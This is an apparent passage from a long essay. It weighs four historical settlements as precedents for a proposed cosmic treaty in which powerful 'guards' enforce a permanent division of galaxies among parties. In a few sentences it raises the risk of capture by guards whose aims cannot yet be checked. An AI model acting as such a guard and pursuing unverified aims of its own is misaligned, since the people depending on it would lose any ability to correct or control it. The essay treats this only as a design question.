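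The guards might not be ready when the term ends. If the parties left without them and someone eventually tried to trigger vacuum decay, Binder's estimate implies a 25 per cent chance of losing everything the decay could reach. Another century under the authority would add only about 1 per cent to the risk of capture, so renewal would be better as long as the parties were making real progress on checking the guards' aims. C might withhold its key to extract a larger share. The treaty should specify that if a party refuses, the best guards available at that point take effect and the ban on unguarded launches remains, so that C gains no freedom to launch by refusing.

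## Testing the design against past divisions

People have tried several parts of this design on a smaller scale. In 1820 the United States Congress drew a line through land that few American settlers had reached. The main naval powers fixed shares of military strength in 1922, and Lebanon's leaders fixed shares of political office in 1943. In 1959 twelve governments agreed to leave the ownership of Antarctica undecided. The first three agreements broke down within 35 years, and the fourth is still in force.

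### A line across unsettled land

By the end of 1819 the United States had eleven states that allowed slavery and eleven that banned it, and Missouri wanted to join as a slave state. Congress admitted Maine as a free state at the same time, which kept the two sides equal in the Senate, as Teaching American History's *Missouri Compromise Act* explains. Congress also drew a line at 36°30′ north through the rest of the Louisiana Territory, which the country had bought from France in 1803. A clause reprinted in the historian James Huston's *Missouri Compromise (1820)* "forever prohibited" slavery north of the line, except in Missouri.

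The compromise therefore fixed both a border and a balance of votes, and the two soon came into conflict. The land south of the line had room for little more than Arkansas and what is now Oklahoma, while the land north of it later became all or part of nine states. Slaveholders were going to run out of territory first, as C might in its half of the sky, and could keep their equality in the Senate only by finding land that the line didn't cover. The annexation of Texas and the war with Mexico provided that land in the 1840s, but California's admission as a free state in 1850 ended the Senate balance.

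The first clear sign of failure came that same year, when Congress organised New Mexico and Utah without any ban on slavery instead of extending the line to the land taken from Mexico. This new compromise lasted four years, although Democrats had praised it as a permanent solution, according to the encyclopedia entry *Kansas-Nebraska Act 10 Stat 277 (1854)*.

The ban on slavery was meant to last "forever", but it was an ordinary law that any later Congress could repeal. In January 1854 Senator Stephen Douglas of Illinois introduced a bill to organise the land west of Missouri as two territories, Kansas and Nebraska, and let the settlers decide about slavery. The Senate passed it by 37 votes to 14, as the U.S. Senate's *Kansas-Nebraska Act* recounts. The Act, reprinted in the University of Wisconsin's *The Kansas-Nebraska Act, 1854*, declared the old ban "inoperative and void". Three years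 later, in the Dred Scott case, the Supreme Court ruled that the ban had been unconstitutional, according to the National Archives' *Milestone Documents*.

The new rule favored whichever side could get more voters into Kansas, so activists from both sides hurried there. In early 1855 a census found about 2,900 eligible voters. A few weeks later about 6,300 people voted in the election for the first legislature, most of them men who had crossed from Missouri to vote. Kansas soon had two rival governments, and dozens of people died in the fighting. Because a small majority could win the whole territory, a little extra effort could gain a side a great deal, which corresponds to a high *r* in the contest between B and C over a second galaxy.

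This is fairly good evidence for allocating land before anyone can settle it. No such race for Kansas took place while the line was law, although the government had also reserved most of the area for Native Americans and kept settlers out. The episode is stronger evidence against letting a majority redraw the line later. Under the minimal code, only the owner can give up territory, so the guards would have ignored Douglas's Act.

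They wouldn't have ended the quarrel, because each side objected to what the other did in its own territory, and neither could ignore the other despite the border. The Compromise of 1850 included a strict Fugitive Slave Act, which required northerners to help return people who had escaped. The roughly 1.5 million people who were enslaved in 1820 had no say in the division. If it had been permanent, their descendants might have remained enslaved for ever. B should therefore insist on the ban on mass suffering before it agrees to make C's borders permanent.

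### A ratio based on one census

Lebanon's National Pact was an unwritten agreement between the country's Christian president and its Sunni Muslim prime minister, made in 1943 as French rule was ending. Christians would stop looking to France for protection, and Muslims would give up hopes of joining a larger Arab state. The president would always be a Maronite Christian and the prime minister a Sunni, and Christians would have six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims. The ratio was based on a 1932 census that had found a narrow Christian majority.

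Muslims then had more children than Christians, and more Christians emigrated. If two groups start equal and one grows 1.5 percentage points a year faster, the slower one falls to 30 per cent of the population in less than 60 years. The encyclopedia entry *Ta'if Accord* estimates that Lebanon became 70 to 75 per cent Muslim, and describes the old allocation of seats as based on the "fiction of a Christian majority".

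Lebanon has not held an official census since 1932. If shares depend on a measured quantity, the warning sign to expect is a refusal to measure it, and in Lebanon this appeared decades before the war. Avoiding a census was partly dishonest, but there was also a practical reason for it. A new count would have shown exactly how much of the Christians' share was owed to Muslims, and nobody could have supervised the transfer. The army could not have supervised it because its soldiers came from the same communities, and the army broke apart soon after the civil war began in 1975.

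The ratio was only one cause of that war. *Taif's peace pact for Lebanon*, in Arab News, attributes the conflict "partly" to the failure to adjust the seats as the population changed. Palestinian armed groups were fighting Israel from Lebanese territory, and the Lebanese disagreed over whether to stop them. People in poor regions resented Beirut, the parties had private militias, and Syria and Israel both sent troops. A fair census in 1970 might have made a settlement easier, or it might have started the war five years earlier.

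In October 1989, 62 surviving members of parliament met in the Saudi resort of Taif and agreed after 23 days to divide the seats equally. According to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Taif Accord*, parliament grew to 108 members. The previous 99 seats had been split six to five, with 54 for Christians and 45 for Muslims. Equal division gave each side 54, so the Muslims got all nine new seats and the Christians lost none. B and C couldn't copy this method, because any galaxy that B gains has to come from someone else unless weaker dark energy brings more galaxies within reach.

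The change was also smaller than it looks. If Muslims are 70 per cent of the population, the old ratio gave Christians 2.8 times as many seats per person as Muslims, and the new one gives them 2.3 times as many. The equal split has still lasted, probably in part because it doesn't depend on a population count. Under the accord (United Nations, 2024), the split was to last only until parliament passed an election law "free of sectarian restriction", but members elected under the sectarian system have had little reason to pass one.

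Taif also had an enforcer, the Syrian army. Syria's mandate from the Arab League had expired in 1982, but its troops were still in Lebanon, and the accord approved their presence. They stayed until 2005. The first president elected under the accord was killed by a car bomb 17 days later. The accord also called for disarming the militias, but Hezbollah, the strongest, kept its weapons. The Peace Accords Matrix rates the accord's implementation after ten years at 59 out of 100.

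Lebanon's experience supports tying shares to territory rather than to membership numbers, as the parties' lists and sky border already do. It also gives reason to doubt that the temporary authority meant to control weapons in the Solar System would later disband. Syria had much less power than that authority would have, yet it stayed in Lebanon more than two decades past its mandate.

### Fixed shares of naval power

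After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were planning large new battle fleets that their governments would have preferred not to pay for. In 1922 they signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy that capped the tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) reprints the treaty in full.

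| Country | Capital ships, tons | Aircraft carriers, tons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

These figures give a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. Japan's naval planners thought three-fifths of the American fleet was too little to win a war in the Pacific. Roger Dingman, a historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, explains that Japan accepted the ratio in return for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands. An American fleet crossing the ocean would then have had nowhere nearby to refuel and repair.

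The same ratio of ships thus produced different balances of power in different places. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation, 1927-1936*, argues that the ratio made Japan superior in the waters off China, even though it was meant to let the three navies meet there on equal terms. Parity with America also left Britain weaker, because Britain had to spread its ships across an empire while the United States could concentrate its own. Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, admitted that nobody had calculated the ratio from military needs, and called it "a practical principle of easy application". B and C would face the same problem if they tried to equalise their fleets, because equal numbers of warships wouldn't give them equal security if one had twice as many worlds to guard.

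The treaty had no inspectors. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of arms agreements between the wars, found no sign that the negotiators had considered using them. Each government had to tell the others when it authorised a replacement capital ship or carrier, when it laid the keel, and how large the ship would be. Beyond that, the navies seem to have relied on their attachés, the officers stationed at embassies abroad. Battleships are easy to monitor this way because they take years to build and nobody can hide one or turn it into something else.

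Smaller ships were harder to check. The 1968 study concluded that the signatories had kept the naval treaties, but Hall reports that two classes of Japanese cruisers, declared at the legal limit of 10,000 tons, were about 3,000 tons, or 30 per cent, heavier. If so, nobody stopped the violation, and the attachés' general satisfaction with their information is weak evidence that the parties complied. American officers did suspect Japan of secretly fortifying its Pacific islands, which no naval observer could visit. Japanese records didn't confirm this, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, but the suspicion helped convince Americans that Japan wouldn't honour any treaty. Inspections that found nothing would still have been useful because they could have eased this suspicion.

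More surprisingly, the same study claims that closer supervision did not go with better compliance. Germany repeatedly violated the Versailles treaty of 1919, which had elaborate inspections, while countries mostly kept the agreements they had negotiated freely. The study attributes the difference to whether the victors had imposed the terms. That is plausible, but the comparison can't show that inspection is useless, because the victors sent inspectors where they most expected cheating. It does suggest that the guards would have much more to do if C signed the code under threat.

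The treaty also left a large gap. A warship of 10,000 tons or less with guns no wider than eight inches didn't count as a capital ship, and a country could build as many as it liked, so designers aimed for exactly those limits. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) credits the Washington conference with creating this type of ship. The shift was an early sign of failure, and in 1925 a newspaper in the Papers Past archive warned of a new race in the classes of ship the treaty didn't limit.

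A conference in Geneva failed to close the gap in 1927. The three largest naval powers closed it in London in 1930, when Japan accepted just under 70 per cent of American strength in smaller ships overall but only about 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. The Solar System treaty will need to define heavy weapons, and any threshold in the definition will encourage parties to design weapons that fall just below it. Forethought's exemption for very slow probes has the same weakness.

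The Japanese supporters of the London agreement suffered for it. Prime Minister Hamaguchi forced it through over the objections of the navy's chief of staff. An attacker shot him weeks later, and he died the following year. Opponents of the treaties gradually took over the navy. By the mid-1930s they wanted parity, partly because the ratio had come to stand for national rank as well as military strength. On 29 December 1934 the government gave the required two years' notice. Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, told the Americans that Japan wanted to end the ratio system. Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, expressed regret but accepted that any country has a right not to renew a treaty. Japan left the next conference in January 1936, and the limits expired at the end of that year.

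Hall notes that Japan's building programmes of 1931 and 1934 included many ships due for completion in 1937, just after the limits were to end. Any temporary rule in the design could invite similar planning. If C knows when the Solar System authority's control of weapons will lapse, it will probably plan for the day after. The gradual handover to the guards would make such planning less rewarding, provided it finished before the authority's powers expired.

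Even a treaty that ended this way may have been worth signing. It saved all three countries money for over a decade and, in Hall's view, let Britain give up naval supremacy to the United States without a ruinous arms race. It is less clear that the treaty caused the restraint. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, argues that arms control typically reflects, rather than creates, a state's willingness to limit its weapons. The naval record fits that view fairly well, since the limits worked while all three governments wanted to save money and failed once Japan cared more about gaining an empire.

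In 1930 Greece and Turkey made a looser agreement, promising to give each other six months' notice before ordering or starting a new warship, without setting any ratio. According to the 1968 study, this agreement kept working after the Washington system had collapsed. B and C could add a similar rule while they share a solar system, because advance notice is useful even if they can't agree on what would count as equal strength.

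### Claims set aside in Antarctica

Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica before 1959, and some of the claims overlapped, according to Arctic Portal's *International Agreements*. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none but reserved the right to make their own. The Antarctic Treaty left all these positions as they were. Article IV, in the United Nations Treaty Series (1961), provides that nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and that no country may make a new claim or enlarge an existing one.

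This rule removes the legal reward for getting somewhere first. Argentina would not strengthen its legal claim by building ten stations on land that Britain also claims. The treaty allows only peaceful activities and bans nuclear explosions. It has no police, but the parties carry out inspections themselves, and all areas and stations must be open to them at all times (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2020).

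The Antarctic Treaty has survived at least one serious test, the 1982 war between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands. The two countries' Antarctic claims overlap, yet both stayed in the treaty and neither fought in the area it covers. This is evidence that the treaty was well designed, because both governments had strong political reasons to extend the dispute further south but little to gain legally by doing so.

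Interest in minerals could have been a second test. Governments spent much of the 1980s negotiating rules for Antarctic mining, then abandoned the rules and banned mining altogether. NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* records that the ban is part of a protocol signed in Madrid in 1991 and in force since 1998. But the signatories gave up almost nothing at the time, because nobody was mining there and most of the continent lies under about two kilometres of ice. From 2048, any of the treaty's decision-making members can call for a review of the protocol. A campaign to allow mining before then, or a government turning inspectors away, would be an early sign of trouble.

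Cooperation over Antarctica has continued at sea, but it has been harder than on land, perhaps because there is money to be made from fishing. A separate convention covers the surrounding ocean, where ships catch krill and toothfish. Its members decide by consensus, and China and Russia have repeatedly blocked proposals for large new marine reserves.

Low stakes therefore probably explain most of the treaty's survival, and Article IV explains why small disputes haven't grown. Nobody will be able to separate the two effects until someone finds something in Antarctica worth breaking the treaty for. The stakes in space are very high from the start, and C would hardly care about a rule denying it legal title to a galaxy it had already seized.

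A freeze like Article IV is more useful before departure, while ships are still improving and C has little to gain by leaving early. During that period the parties could agree that no launch, landing or base creates a claim, and could inspect one another's launch sites without warning. They would still have to finish the division before ships stopped improving, whereas the Antarctic governments have never had to settle their claims by a deadline.

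### Comparing the four settlements

| | Missouri Compromise | National Pact | Washington Naval Treaty | Antarctic Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it fixed | A border through unsettled land, with equal votes in the Senate | Top offices and a 6 to 5 ratio of seats | Tonnage of the largest warships | Existing claims, without deciding between them |
| Who enforced it | Congress, which could repeal it | Nobody; after Taif, Syria's army | Each government, watched by the others' attachés | The parties, by inspecting each other |
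| What changed | New land outside the line, and the loss of equality in the Senate | The balance of population | Ship design and Japan's ambitions | Interest in minerals and fishing |
| First sign of failure | The decision in 1850 not to extend the line | No new census | A race in cruisers | None decisive so far |
| What it tests in the cosmic design | Dividing the sky in advance | Shares that follow members | Limits on forces before departure | Denying any reward for an early landing |

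Cheating played a small part in the three failures. Congress repealed the Missouri line by a lawful vote, and Japan gave notice that it was leaving the naval treaty, as the treaty allowed. Lebanon's leaders kept to the 6 to 5 ratio until the war. Guards who watched only for broken rules would have reported some cruisers over the treaty's weight limit and missed nearly everything else that led to the failures.

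Under the minimal code, no majority can lawfully repeal the borders and no party can lawfully withdraw, so a party with a serious grievance may have no peaceful way to pursue it. Lebanon came closest to this position, because the people who benefited from the ratio could block any change to it. Guards with overwhelming force might prevent a war where Lebanon's army could not, but they would have to contain the grievance for billions of years. Contracts do give C one peaceful option, since it can buy territory from B if it has something B wants.

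Unequal growth caused the trouble in each case. Lebanon's Muslims and Japan were gaining strength and wanted shares to match. Slaveholders were losing influence in Congress and wanted more land before they lost the power to demand it, which resembles the reasoning behind a preventive war. B and C should therefore expect demands for revision from the party falling behind as well as the one pulling ahead.

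The warnings came years before these divisions broke down. Four years passed between the 1850 compromise and the repeal of the Missouri line, and nine between the newspaper's warning about cruisers and Japan's notice. In Lebanon the parties had decades. During that time the parties could still change the terms, as the naval powers did in 1930. A, B and C couldn't make a comparable repair after leaving the Solar System, so a refused inspection or a new weapon just below a legal limit would be most useful as a warning before anyone left.

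### Limits of the historical evidence

These four cases were picked mainly to illustrate ways a division can fail, so they can't be used to estimate what proportion of settlements fail. The 1968 study of arms agreements warns that the treaties between the wars can supply a precedent for almost any argument, and so can four cases from different centuries.

Their timescale is also far too short. Suppose a settlement has the same chance of collapsing every year. Antarctica's 65 years without a collapse rule out a yearly chance above about 1 in 22, with 95 per cent confidence. For a settlement to have a 50 per cent chance of lasting a million years, its yearly chance of collapse must be about 1 in 1.4 million. Even a hundred treaties that had each lasted 65 years without failing would only rule out a yearly chance above about 1 in 2,200.

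None of the four had an enforcer like the proposed guards. Congress changed its mind, Lebanon's army split, and Syria pursued its own interests. If the guards work, the design would therefore do better than these cases suggest. Whether the guards will work is the harder question, and the cases don't help answer it, because no past government has had to trust machines stronger than everyone in the country or lived with a code that nobody could ever amend.

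Territory was also less permanent in these cases. The United States made the dispute over slavery's borders worse by acquiring new land, and Missourians could cross into Kansas, vote and return the same day. Galaxies are much harder to reach, and cosmic expansion will eventually make most borders between groups impossible to cross. A settled division in space should therefore be more stable than these cases suggest, at least once the parties have arrived and built their defences.

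The speed of light, however, would slow negotiations between distant colonies. The Washington treaty took about ninety days to negotiate, and Lebanon's deputies ended their deadlock in 23 days by meeting in one hotel. If B's and C's colonies had a similar dispute and were as far apart as the Milky Way and Andromeda, a single offer and reply would take 5 million years.
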